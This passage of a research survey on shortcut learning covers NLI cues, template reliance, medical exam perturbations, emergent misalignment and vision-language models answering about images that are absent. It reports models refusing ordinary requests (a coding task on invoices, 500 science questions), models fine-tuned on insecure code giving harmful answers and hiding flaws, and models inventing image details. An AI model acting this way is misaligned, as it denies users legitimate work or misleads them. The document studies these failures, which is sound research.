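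So current models can use the cues, but that doesn't show they depend on them, because guessing from "not" is sensible when someone has deleted the nouns. On complete sentences without the cues, all eight models scored between 93% and 98%, only one to five points below their scores on the MultiNLI-style ones. The new examples were fairly easy, and a harder set might show a larger gap.

### The word-overlap rule

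A model can also use both the premise and the hypothesis while ignoring their meaning. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models answered "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis appeared in the premise. Their test set, HANS, contains examples where this rule fails.

The premise "The judge was paid by the actor" implies the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". The overlap rule correctly predicts "entailment" here, since every word in the hypothesis appears in the premise. If the premise is instead "The actor was paid by the judge", the same words appear, so the rule still predicts "entailment". That is now wrong, because the judge paid the actor. To get both examples right, a model has to use the word order and the "was ... by" construction to work out who paid whom.

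MultiNLI's training data contain 2,158 examples in which the overlap rule gives the right answer and 261 in which it gives the wrong one. Getting all 261 wrong would lower accuracy on the 392,702 training examples by less than 0.07 percentage points. About half of the 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could learn to treat those as exceptions and keep the rule for everything else.

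BERT, then one of the best models, scored 84% on MultiNLI. On HANS it nearly always answered "entailment", and it failed every example where the hypothesis swapped the subject and object. Crowd workers averaged only 76% on HANS, but they did equally well whether the rule gave the right answer or the wrong one.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data. The retrained BERT did very well on HANS, and its MultiNLI score rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%. Both versions would therefore belong in any reasonable near-optimal set for MultiNLI, although the original predicts that "The judge called the lawyer" entails "The lawyer called the judge".

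HANS separately tests hypotheses that reuse the premise's words in a different order, copy an unbroken run of its words, or copy a complete clause. When *UNMASK* (2026) repeated the BERT experiment with three seeds, average accuracy on the examples where the rule fails was 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% for these three types. The first figure had a standard deviation of 9.8 points, so the result depended on the seed, as it did for gender cues in the retrained BERT models. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4, a 2023 model, did far better, getting 100%, 73.5% and 80% right without any examples in its prompt.

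### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

A language model can learn to treat grammar alone as a cue if questions on one subject tend to have the same form. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) illustrates this with the question "Where is Paris located?", which consists of an adverb, a verb, a proper noun and another verb. "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" has the same sequence of parts of speech but no meaning, and a model still answered "France".

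The researchers call such a sequence a template. To control which templates a model saw, they fine-tuned OLMo-2 models (trained them further) on 21,606 statements built from Wikipedia facts, each linking a subject to an object that the model had to supply. Statements about which country a place is in always followed one template, and statements about the genre of a creative work followed another. They kept the wording vague so that no single word would indicate the subject area. They then tested the models with the original wording and four changes to it:

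| Version | What changes | Example for a country |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nothing | Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with ... |
| Synonym | Words, but not template or meaning | Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to ... |
| Antonym | Words are replaced with opposites, same template | Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with ... |
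| Disfluent | Random words, same template | Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under ... |
| Paraphrase | Template, but not meaning | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Paris and ... |

In the main test, the researchers swapped templates across subject areas. They put a place and its country into the genre template, which gave roughly "Paris, in the most straightforward terms, evidently shares an established relationship with ...". The correct answer was still "France". Each cell in the table below shows accuracy with the usual template, followed by accuracy after the swap.

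| Model size | Exact | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.53 → 0.44 |
| 7B | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.75 → 0.63 |
| 13B | 0.94 → 0.40 | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.93 → 0.56 | 0.13 → 0.24 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

Accuracy on the exact wording fell by 41 to 54 points when only the template changed, so the models had not simply memorised that Paris goes with France. If they had, they would have given the same answer whatever sentence surrounded "Paris". Memorised pairs may still account for the answers that stayed right after the template changed. The models had not just memorised whole sentences either, since synonyms made almost no difference.

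The high scores on antonyms are weaker evidence than they seem that the models ignored meaning, because the antonym prompts are odd. To "lack a superficial detachment" means, if anything, to be connected, because the two negatives cancel. Even where the meaning is reversed, a prompt such as "Paris rarely connects to ..." has no obvious correct ending.

The models' accuracy on the disfluent prompts was at most 0.24, even though these prompts follow the usual grammatical template exactly. A model that used only the template should have done well on them, so the models apparently also needed the template to be filled with sensible words.

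The vague wording also makes the swap weaker evidence of a flaw in the models. A person asked to complete "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with ..." could reasonably say the Seine or fashion. In the training data, the template was often the best available clue that the answer should be a country, so it was reasonable for models to rely on it. The experiment shows that models readily learn to link a template with a subject, but not that they would follow the template if the question were clear.

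Results on released models were weaker and more mixed. The researchers took classification tasks from a public collection that OLMo-2-7B had trained on, and reworded the instructions. After the swap, accuracy with synonyms on a tweet sentiment task fell from 0.85 to 0.48 for OLMo-2-7B and from 0.69 to 0.36 for GPT-4o, while Llama-4-Maverick stayed at 0.33. On an inference task, GPT-4o scored 0.89 with random words but only 0.44 with synonyms, which is hard to explain by any kind of cue.

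The numbers for the released models would show a drop even if the models did not use templates. Shaib and colleagues could not tell which templates belonged to which examples for these models, so they counted a template as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its exact wording. A model that gets an example right or wrong will usually do the same when a few words change. On the tweets, the scores of Llama-4-Maverick and GPT-4o-mini are all multiples of one sixth, one eighth or one ninth, so each probably rests on very few cases. Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because nobody outside the companies knows whether these models were trained on the tasks.

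### Cues that trigger the wrong behaviour

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about deployed models. Post-training turns a model of text into an assistant. Developers assemble the data for it from many datasets, such as one for writing code and another for refusing harmful requests. The examples show the model what a behaviour looks like, but rarely when it is inappropriate. If the coding examples happen to use formal language, the model may learn to respond to formal language with code.

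When the researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused an ordinary programming request involving invoices and vouchers, apparently because of the financial words. GPT-5.1 wrote a program in response to a list of suggestions for different kinds of weather, perhaps because the list repeated the word "if".

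The researchers found these cases with an automated search. A language model writes prompts with randomly chosen attributes, such as a topic or a style of request, and a second model scores how inappropriate each response is. The search then favours the attributes that led to the worst responses and repeats. For Haiku 4.5, 52% of the final prompts produced an unwarranted contradiction, compared with 9% for the larger Opus 4.5. These rates don't measure how often the failures occur in everyday use, because the search favours prompts that cause them. Most failures persisted when the researchers reworded the prompts.

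Nobody outside the companies can check what in the training data caused these failures. For Tülu 3, a model with public training data, Murray and colleagues traced many similar failures to specific patterns in its training examples.

### Exam questions without the right answer

Researchers can also look for unintended cues by changing a familiar question without changing the knowledge needed to answer it. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the correct option in multiple-choice medical questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 questions. A model that uses medical knowledge to work out the correct treatment should select the new option, whereas one that picks whichever option usually goes with the symptoms will pick a wrong one.

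All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84% and o3-mini from 96% to 79%. Both work through a problem at length before answering. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 81% to 43%, and the other three (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) each lost 26 to 37 points. The researchers ran the tests in early 2025, so the results are weak evidence about today's models.

The difficulty probably didn't stay the same. Recognising one good option is easier than rejecting every bad one, particularly in medicine, where a second-best treatment can look acceptable. Models may also avoid "none of the others" for reasons unrelated to medicine. *None of the Others* (2025) made the same change to general exam questions and found that accuracy fell by 10% to 92.5%, depending on the model. Some models did worse than random guessing. The paper suggests they had learned that this option is rarely correct,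 which would also be a shortcut, but one based on exam patterns.

In *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), language models' accuracy fell from 63.2% to 28.5% when "none of the above" became the right answer. Fine-tuning on such questions raised it to 57.7%. The models presumably learned few new facts from the fine-tuning, so much of the original drop probably came from the unfamiliar format.

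A test on newer models withheld the answer options altogether. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave medical questions to 14 models, the newest being GPT-5.6 Luna from July 2026. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% with the options to 50.9% without them. Removing the options makes the questions harder, because the model has to recall an answer instead of recognising it. Some questions may also not have a single good answer without the options.

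The researchers also tested for memorisation by showing the models only the options and asking them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models reconstructed about one question in four, but their accuracy held up on the questions they couldn't reconstruct. High exam scores therefore seem to depend partly on having options to choose from, and less on having seen the questions before.

### Fine-tuning on a narrow task

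An objective can also leave open how a model behaves on inputs that are missing from its training data. In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to answer programming requests with code that contained security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then wrote insecure code, but also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. This effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

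The fine-tuning objective averages the loss over programming requests only. Suppose one model writes insecure code but is otherwise unchanged, and another has become malicious in general. If both write the same code, they have the same loss and the same held-out score. Most people would probably expect fine-tuning to produce the first model, but the objective does not favor it over the second.

Two control experiments help explain the result. Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the training examples presented as educational, so the flaws alone weren't enough to cause it. One plausible explanation is that a generally harmful assistant would give someone flawed code without telling them, and that becoming such an assistant is a simpler change for the model than learning to be harmful only when writing code. A helpful assistant would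 write flawed code for a lesson, so the educational examples don't require the model to change its general behaviour. Inoculation prompting, a later remedy, uses the same idea.

The effect also occurs outside code. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data, and the share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%.

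If the objective leaves the choice open, we might expect some training runs to produce the narrow model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to find such a run by varying the learning schedule. No strong run had better general behaviour at a similar or lower training loss. As with shortcuts that appear in every run, this doesn't settle whether the narrow solution fits the data less well. They also found that a model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning partly predicted how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. So what the model learned earlier seems to influence its behaviour where the new data give no guidance.

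*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical. It reproduced the misalignment but found it very sensitive to minor properties of the training data. A handful of good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, but much of this effect depended on the length of the responses. When the researchers evened out the lengths without changing the content, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Response length, an unintended feature, had made the misalignment seem easier to reverse than it was.

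Emergent misalignment resembles a shortcut in that several models satisfy the objective, training produces one that nobody wanted, and tests on the training task don't reveal the problem. It differs in that a model fine-tuned on insecure code need not be using a wrong feature of the programming requests, and the failure can occur even when the correlations between features and right answers still hold. The model does what its examples demonstrated and extends that behaviour to questions the examples never covered. More varied programming requests would therefore not necessarily help, whereas photographs of cows on beaches would help the cow classifier.

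### Whether scale and broad pretraining remove the problem

Larger models trained on more text should learn what sentences mean more easily, and so need cues less. Results on HANS partly support this. In *Lost in Inference* (2024), Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found that accuracy rose with size. Memorisation is unlikely to explain this, because they found almost no HANS text in the training data of similar models they had trained themselves. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), six models were more than 95% accurate at judging whether a conclusion follows logically, a task in which the conclusion's believability can be a misleading cue.

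Yuan and colleagues reported the opposite trend, with larger models more likely to use shortcuts. They tested Llama 2 on HANS examples in which the hypothesis rearranges the premise's words. With three examples in the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model got 100% right when the hypothesis followed from the premise and 3.6% when it didn't. The 7-billion-parameter model got 66.5% and 75.3%. But the smaller model was right on only 40% of ordinary MultiNLI examples, not much better than guessing, so it may have avoided the shortcut by not learning the task. Without examples in the prompt, the larger model did no worse than the smaller one.

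Other results give better reason to doubt that making models larger is enough. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) tested whether models assign higher probability to possible events than to impossible ones when related words make the impossible event sound natural. In some model families, the smaller versions did better. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters kept almost the same share of their MultiNLI advantage when nouns were removed (68% and 70%), although the larger model was clearly better on the harder ANLI examples.

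Reasoning before answering may help more than increasing a model's size. When Yuan and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 work through each example step by step, its accuracy rose from 3.6% to 66.2% on the examples where it had followed the overlap rule. The two reasoning models also lost the least in the medical test. In Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's study, the only reasoning model, Grok 4.7, was also the only model that kept nearly as much of its advantage on ANLI as on MultiNLI. These comparisons include few reasoning models, and those differ from the other models in other ways too.

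Pretraining also can't rule out a cue that the fine-tuning data introduce later. The OLMo-2 models in Shaib and colleagues' experiment had trained on about 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) before they learned from 21,606 examples to link templates with subjects. The drop after the swap was as large for the 13-billion-parameter model as for the 1-billion-parameter one.

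## Vision-language models that answer without using the image

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and produces an answer in text. Engineers usually build one by connecting an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into numbers, to a language model already trained on a large amount of text. They then train the combined model on images, questions and correct answers, with an objective that scores only the answer. The model can therefore do well by guessing the likely answer from the question, much as classifiers labelled sentence pairs from the hypothesis alone. For vision-language models, we can calculate how much using the image improves the score.

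### Questions about images that nobody attached

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", without attaching any image. The questions covered 20 categories, from chest X-rays to satellite pictures. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all leading models in late 2025. On average, they answered over 60% of the time without expressing doubt or mentioning that the image was missing. The researchers call this a mirage. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas license plate number, BYR 3342, and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. Asked which tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

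How often models answer as if they had an image when none was provided depends heavily on the prompt. An instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. In the companies' own chat applications, models detected the missing image more often, but a line stating that the message had one attachment eliminated most of this improvement.

The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five types of medical image, 200 times each, with a prompt that falsely stated an image was attached. The model reported illnesses, including heart attacks and melanoma, much more often than normal findings. Because of the false statement, the experiment doesn't show how often the model diagnoses from missing images when given ordinary prompts. It does resemble a real fault in which an upload fails but the surrounding software still reports an attachment.

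### Benchmark scores without images

Asadi and colleagues then ran four models on six standard benchmarks with and without the images. Without them, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. Some of that accuracy comes from lucky guesses, because most of the questions are multiple choice. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of medical questions with five options, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with images and 43.9% without, so it kept 67% of its accuracy. Guessing would score 20%, and with that subtracted from both scores, GPT-5.1 kept 52%. Gemini 3 Pro kept only 47% to 55% on the three benchmarks for which the paper gives exact counts, even before correcting for guessing.

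The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large benchmark of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat every leading vision-language model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen2.5 is about nine months older than ReXVQA, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the questions.

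The result shows that the wording of the questions and options gives away many answers, and that a model can learn the pattern through training. A vision-language model trained on the same questions could lower its loss in the same way. The comparison with radiologists isn't a fair test of medical skill, since they had not studied 100,000 questions from the same source.

### Why accuracy fell when a model was told to guess

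Benchmark builders often look for questions that don't need the image by removing it and asking a model to guess. Asadi and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks without the images, once with the usual prompt and once with an added statement that the image had been removed and that the model should take its best guess. Accuracy was lower with the added statement on all three. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, accuracy was higher with the usual prompt in 23 subjects, higher with the guessing prompt in five, and equal in two.

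The information available was the same in both cases, so the model must have used it differently. The researchers suggest that when a model is told to guess, it reasons cautiously from the obvious clues in the question. With the usual prompt, they suggest, it describes an image that fits the question as if one were there, and so draws on subtler patterns, such as the kind of picture that usually comes with that wording. In support, they found that naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, which suggests that the model had learned patterns specific to particular benchmarks.

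They describe this explanation as inferential. More simply, the prompt's wording could have caused some of the drop. The added statement asked for a written reason and contradicted the rest of the prompt, which still told the model to answer from the provided image. Either way, a benchmark builder who relies on guessing will miss questions that a model can answer without the image.

The researchers instead deleted every question that any of the tested models got right without the image under the usual prompt. This left about a quarter of each of three benchmarks and changed the ranking of the models on two of them. The method also deletes many sound questions, because if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on $1 - 0.8^3 = 49\%$ of questions.

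### What ignoring the image costs

In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) trace mirages to the training objective. Let $V$ be the image, $Q$ the question and $A$ the correct answer. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives $A$, measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2.

Consider first a model that ignores the image. For a question $q$, let $P(a \mid q)$ be how often each answer is correct across all the images that come with that question in the training distribution, and let $r(a)$ be the model's probabilities. Its average loss on the question is

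$$-\sum_a P(a \mid q)\log_2 r(a) = -\sum_a P(a \mid q)\log_2 P(a \mid q) + \sum_a P(a \mid q)\log_2\frac{P(a \mid q)}{r(a)}$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the model. The second is never negative, and it is zero only when $r(a)$ equals $P(a \mid q)$. The best such model therefore gives each answer a probability equal to how often it is correct for that wording. Averaged over all questions, its loss is the conditional entropy $H(A \mid Q)$, the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the question is known.

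The same argument applies to a model that uses the image, with $P(a \mid q, v)$ in place of $P(a \mid q)$. The lowest loss it can reach is $H(A \mid Q, V)$. The difference is what the best image-ignoring model loses:

$$\min_{f\ \text{ignoring}\ V} R(f) - \min_f R(f) = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

The last expression is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. If it is smaller than the tolerance $\varepsilon$, the near-optimal set contains a model that never uses the image.

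Suppose people ask "Is there a fracture?" about 1,000 X-rays, that 990 of them show a fracture, and that the X-ray always settles the answer. A perfect reader of X-rays has a loss of zero. The best model that ignores them gives "yes" a probability of 99% every time. It loses $-\log_2 0.99 = 0.0145$ bits on each of the 990 and $-\log_2 0.01 = 6.64$ bits on each of the other ten, which comes to 80.8 bits, or 0.081 per question. The cost rises quickly as the wording becomes less informative:

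| Certainty from the wording alone | Cost of ignoring the image (bits per question) | Mistakes per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.011 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.081 | 10 |
| 90% | 0.469 | 100 |
| 70% | 0.881 | 300 |
| 50% | 1.000 | 500 |

If a model that ignores the X-rays is right 99% of the time, a model that relied only on the X-rays and misread one in fifty would make twice as many mistakes. A model that combines the text and the X-rays well would still score slightly better on the objective. Ahmed and colleagues argue that training then tends to produce models that rely on the text, because the language model starts out good at predicting answers from words, and gradient starvation leaves the image little to contribute.

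The loss added by ignoring the image is an average over questions, so a small share of them can account for most of it. If the wording gives 99% certainty about the answer for nine questions in ten and no information for the remaining tenth, ignoring the image adds $0.9 \times 0.081 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.173$ bits per question, and more than half of this comes from that tenth.

Nobody has measured this quantity for the data used to train a large model. As a rough guide, Ahmed and colleagues tested five commercial and open models on questions from ten datasets, with and without the images. The images raised accuracy by 77 percentage points on scanned documents but by only 1 point on MedXpertQA-MM. The second figure is probably too low, because the experiment cut off long answers. Asadi and colleagues found that images raised GPT-5.1's accuracy on the same benchmark by almost 22 points. Still,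 the objective clearly rewards reading a document much more than reading some kinds of medical image.

### Inputs that training never scores

Ahmed and colleagues' second point concerns images that are missing or wrong, whereas the loss gap concerns a model that ignores images it has been given. Ordinary training data pair each question with a relevant image, never a blank one or another patient's scan, so the loss doesn't depend on how the model responds to those. Similarly, the loss in fine-tuning on insecure code didn't depend on answers to general questions. A model that invents a fracture when the X-ray is missing can therefore have the same loss as one that asks for the X-ray, whatever the value of $I(A; V \mid Q)$.

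What a model does in that case depends on how it generalises. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that it averages over the images that usually come with the question:

$$p(a \mid q, \varnothing) = \int p(a \mid q, v)\,\hat{p}(v \mid q)\,dv$$

Here $\varnothing$ stands for the missing image, and $\hat{p}(v \mid q)$ is the probability of each image $v$ given the question $q$, as learned in training. People tend to collect and discuss scans that show something wrong, so the typical imagined scan would show an illness. This would explain the alarming diagnoses from Gemini 3 Pro, but it depends on an assumption about what networks do that the paper doesn't test directly.

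### Training a model to decline

If the problem is that training never covers these inputs, adding them should help. Ahmed and colleagues paired each of 3,000 questions with four images: the right one, a black one, a wrong one of the same kind (such as another patient's X-ray) and a wrong one of a different kind. They trained the model to give the correct answer when shown the right image and to decline to answer when shown any of the other three. Before this stage, they trained the connection between the image encoder and the language model to match questions with their images.

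They applied the method to ten open models, some with several random seeds, for 15 training runs in all. The test used 1,000 new questions, each with the same four types of image, and a language model judged the responses. When the image was invalid, the models answered as if it were valid 45.0% to 88.2% of the time before training and 2.9% to 18.1% afterwards. Human annotators checked a sample and found that the judge overcounts mirages, but confirmed a large drop, from about 39% to 12% for one model.

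The trained models also refused valid images. Four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that differed only in the seed refused between 3.5% and 25% of them, compared with 2.6% before training. One run of another model refused 44.3%, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. The runs with the fewest mirages refused the most valid images. After the researchers adjusted two of the Qwen runs to refuse equally often, the two runs had similar mirage rates. The seed therefore seems mainly to affect how cautious a model becomes, and less how well it distinguishes valid images from invalid ones.

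Most of the remaining failures involved wrong images of the same kind as the right one, such as an X-ray of a different patient. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the mirage rate fell from 73.9% to 0.4% on blank images but only from 37.5% to 24.4% on these wrong images. A model can recognise a blank image without reading the question, but to notice that an X-ray belongs to a different patient, it has to compare the X-ray's details with the question.

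To find out which examples mattered, the researchers retrained the language model part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different mixtures. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of mirages for each type of invalid image:

| Training examples | Blank | Wrong, same kind | Wrong, different kind | Valid images refused | Accuracy on valid images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 72.4 | 37.2 | 24.6 | 1.6 | 49.0 |
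| Valid images only | 100.0 | 93.6 | 95.6 | 0.0 | 56.2 |
| Valid and blank images | 0.0 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 0.0 | 59.0 |
| Valid images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2 | 72.0 | 68.8 | 0.4 | 56.8 |
| All four types of image | 0.0 | 17.0 | 1.4 | 22.2 | 51.8 |

Training on valid images alone made the model more accurate and more prone to mirages. We would expect this if the objective doesn't specify what to do with invalid images, although the format of the examples may explain part of it. The correct answers were only a few words long, which left no room to express doubt, and an instruction to answer directly was enough to raise the released model's overall mirage rate from 44.7% to 89.9%. Teaching the model to decline unanswerable questions about valid images didn't help; the training had to include examples of declining when the image was invalid.

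The method also worked on MMStar, a benchmark outside the training data. Mirages fell from 38.0% to 5.2%, with almost no change in accuracy. That test also used blank and wrong images, so it doesn't show how a model would handle other faults, such as a scan of the right patient from the wrong year.

### What the failed contrast implies

Ahmed and colleagues also proved a theorem about a different remedy, which is to reward the model for giving the correct answer a higher probability with the right image than with wrong ones. For $K$ candidate images, of which $v_0$ is the right one, each image gets a score, and the loss is low when the right image scores highest:

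$$S_k = \log p(a \mid q, v_k) - \log p(a \mid q, \varnothing), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}} = -\log\frac{e^{S_0}}{\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} e^{S_k}}$$

A model that ignores the image gives all $K$ images the same score, so its contrastive loss is $\log K$, and a model that uses the image can get a lower loss. The theorem states that if the image carries any information, no model that ignores it can minimise the ordinary loss plus a positive multiple $\lambda$ of the contrastive loss.

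When the researchers trained this contrast directly, it barely helped. The mirage rate went from 75.9% to 71.8%, by a stricter judge than the one used above. They tested it on one model with one seed and adjusted only the connection between image encoder and language model, so a longer or broader run might do more. (The matching stage in their main method uses a simpler score, to which the theorem doesn't apply. On its own, that stage increased mirages.)

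The mathematics helps explain the weak result. The term for the missing image is the same for every candidate, so it cancels when the scores are compared, and the contrast never trains the model's response to a missing image. The theorem also adds less than it seems to, because the ordinary loss already ranks the best image-using model above every model that ignores the image whenever the image adds information about the answer. By the theorem's bound, the contrast can lower its loss below $\log K$ by at most $I(A; V \mid Q)$, so it can multiply the original gap by at most $1 + \lambda$. For the fracture question with $\lambda = 1$, that raises the penalty for ignoring the X-ray from 0.081 bits to at most 0.162.

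Measurements on 64 training questions suggest a more basic reason. Before the contrast training, 75% of the time, the model gave the correct answer a higher probability with the right image than with any other image, compared with 20% by chance. Training raised this to 94%. The model was already using images and learned to use them better, but it still described images that weren't there.

The two parts of the theory explain different failures. The loss gap explains how a model could ignore valid images with little increase in loss. The second part explains why mirages occur when the image is missing, and the remedy that worked was adding the examples that training had lacked. In the tests that compared them, training on those examples alone did about as well as the full two-stage method.

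### Answerable without the image, or answered without it

A high score without images shows that a model can answer the questions from the text, but not that it did so when it had the images. A doctor who could guess a diagnosis from the patient's history may still look at the scan. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build *MedQA-MM* around this distinction. They ran 13 configurations of open models on medical multiple-choice questions that come with images. Average accuracy was 62.6% with all the inputs, 54.0% without the image and 29.7% with only the answer options. These figures measure how well the models could answer from each set of inputs.

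Wang and colleagues tested whether models use a particular cue by removing it and leaving the rest of the question unchanged. In 306 questions, the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others, so they rewrote wrong options to match. Accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points, and models chose the rewritten options more often and the unchanged wrong options less often. This is good evidence that models were using length, although the rewriting may also have made the wrong options more plausible. Removing arrows and other marks from images gave mixed results. Some models often mentioned the marks in their explanations but lost little accuracy without them.

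The researchers also assembled 1,000 questions that are harder to answer from the text. Models scored 5.2% on these without the image and 26.6% with the image, question text and options. Guessing would give about 20%, so the 5.2% probably reflects how the questions were selected, which favored those whose text points to a wrong answer. Models scored slightly higher, 28.5%, with the image and options but no question text. Low accuracy without images doesn't guarantee that the selected questions measure image reading well. The researchers attributed 29 of 70 sampled errors to faults in the questions or data.

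A more direct test keeps the question and changes the image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked yes-or-no questions about findings such as a collapsed lung, then replaced the X-ray with another patient's for which the correct answer was the opposite. A model that reads X-rays should change its answer. LLaVA-Med-7B never did, because it answered "yes" to everything. Mistral-Small-4 changed 15% of its correct answers, but it changed almost as many when the new X-ray had the same correct answer. Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma-1.5-4B changed 48% to 54%, about twice as many as when the correct answer stayed the same.

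These three models used the image, but they kept about half of their correct answers when a new X-ray made those answers wrong. Misreading the new X-ray, rather than answering from the text, could account for much of this, since a classifier that received only the X-rays also kept 40.5% of its correct answers.

The results also show that a model's behaviour without an image is a poor guide to its behaviour with one. Gemma-4-26B declined every question about a finding when it had no image. Qwen3-VL-32B answered without an image and still gave 64% of its correct answers, yet with an image it responded to the swap almost as often as Gemma did. *Mirage Probes* (2026), which tries to detect mirages from a model's internal activity, acknowledges that nobody can observe a mirage directly in a response to a real image. It labels responses by comparing them with the model's answers without the image,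 so it may label a response a mirage even though the model used the image and reached the same answer it would have guessed.

### Models released since

The most recent large comparison is *Science Edge Evaluation*, in which Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 28 models 1,116 questions about laboratory data such as spectra and microscope images. The builders had checked that the questions needed their images. Removing the images lowered every model's accuracy, by 14.5 percentage points on average, but the models differed greatly in how often they cited the missing image and withheld an answer:

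| Model | Accuracy with images | Accuracy without images | Declined because the image was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.9% | 31.4% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.7% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 44.2% | 24.5% | 8.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 37.0% | 12.8% | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30.6% | 20.9% | 3.0% |

Some models may have noticed the missing image more often than the last column indicates, because the prompt asked for an answer in a fixed format and a guess with a warning didn't count as declining. Claude Opus 5.5 also refused 500 questions when it had the images, which lowered its score. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy without images is low partly because it declined some questions. It was right on 38% of those it didn't decline.

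OpenAI's models have improved from 13.1% for GPT-5.5 to 48.0% for GPT-6 Astra, but Google's went from 1.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.8% for Gemini 4 Argon, even though Argon is much more accurate. More capable models therefore don't necessarily decline to answer more often. This fits the view that ordinary training doesn't determine how a model responds in these cases, and that the response depends on what else the developer trains for. The companies haven't published enough about their training to confirm this.

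Some newer benchmarks do depend on their images. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tests intuitive judgements about pictures and video, such as whether a seated musician could reach the conductor. The paper reports that GPT-6 Astra passed only 4 of 522 tasks on all three attempts without the pictures and video. By contrast, GPT-6 Luna scored 54.3% on the everyday questions in *HumanVQA* (2026) without the image, compared with 88.4% with it.

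Current models can also give the expected answer when a valid image contradicts it. For *MissingBench-Verified* (2026), researchers edited 452 pictures to remove an essential part of an object and asked nine models whether the part was visible. GPT-6.1 Sol correctly answered that it was missing in 46.9% of the pictures, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 54.2% and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the nine, in 70.1%. Human annotators did so in 97.6%. On the unedited pictures, every model was right at least 94% of the time. Objects without their essential parts are presumably rare in training data, so by the loss-gap calculation, a model that always predicts that the part is there would have only a slightly higher loss. The edits may also be hard for an image encoder to detect, and the experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

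## Reward functions and goals that omit what people care about

A classifier that relies on grass to identify cows fails when someone happens to photograph a cow on a beach. This kind of failure becomes much more likely if engineers use the classifier as an objective. Suppose they train a second system to draw cows and reward each drawing by the classifier's confidence in the label "cow". An empty green field may earn as much reward as a well-drawn cow, and it is easier to draw. Training itself causes a distribution shift, because it pushes the second system towards whatever the classifier scores highly, including pictures unlike any photograph the classifier learned from.

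Developers of language models do something similar. They can't write a formula for a good answer, so they train a reward model on people's preferences and then train the language model to get high scores from it.

### From comparisons to a reward

A language model writes two answers to the same prompt $x$, and a person picks the better one. Call the chosen answer $y^+$ and the rejected one $y^-$. The reward model gives each answer a score $r$, and training minimises

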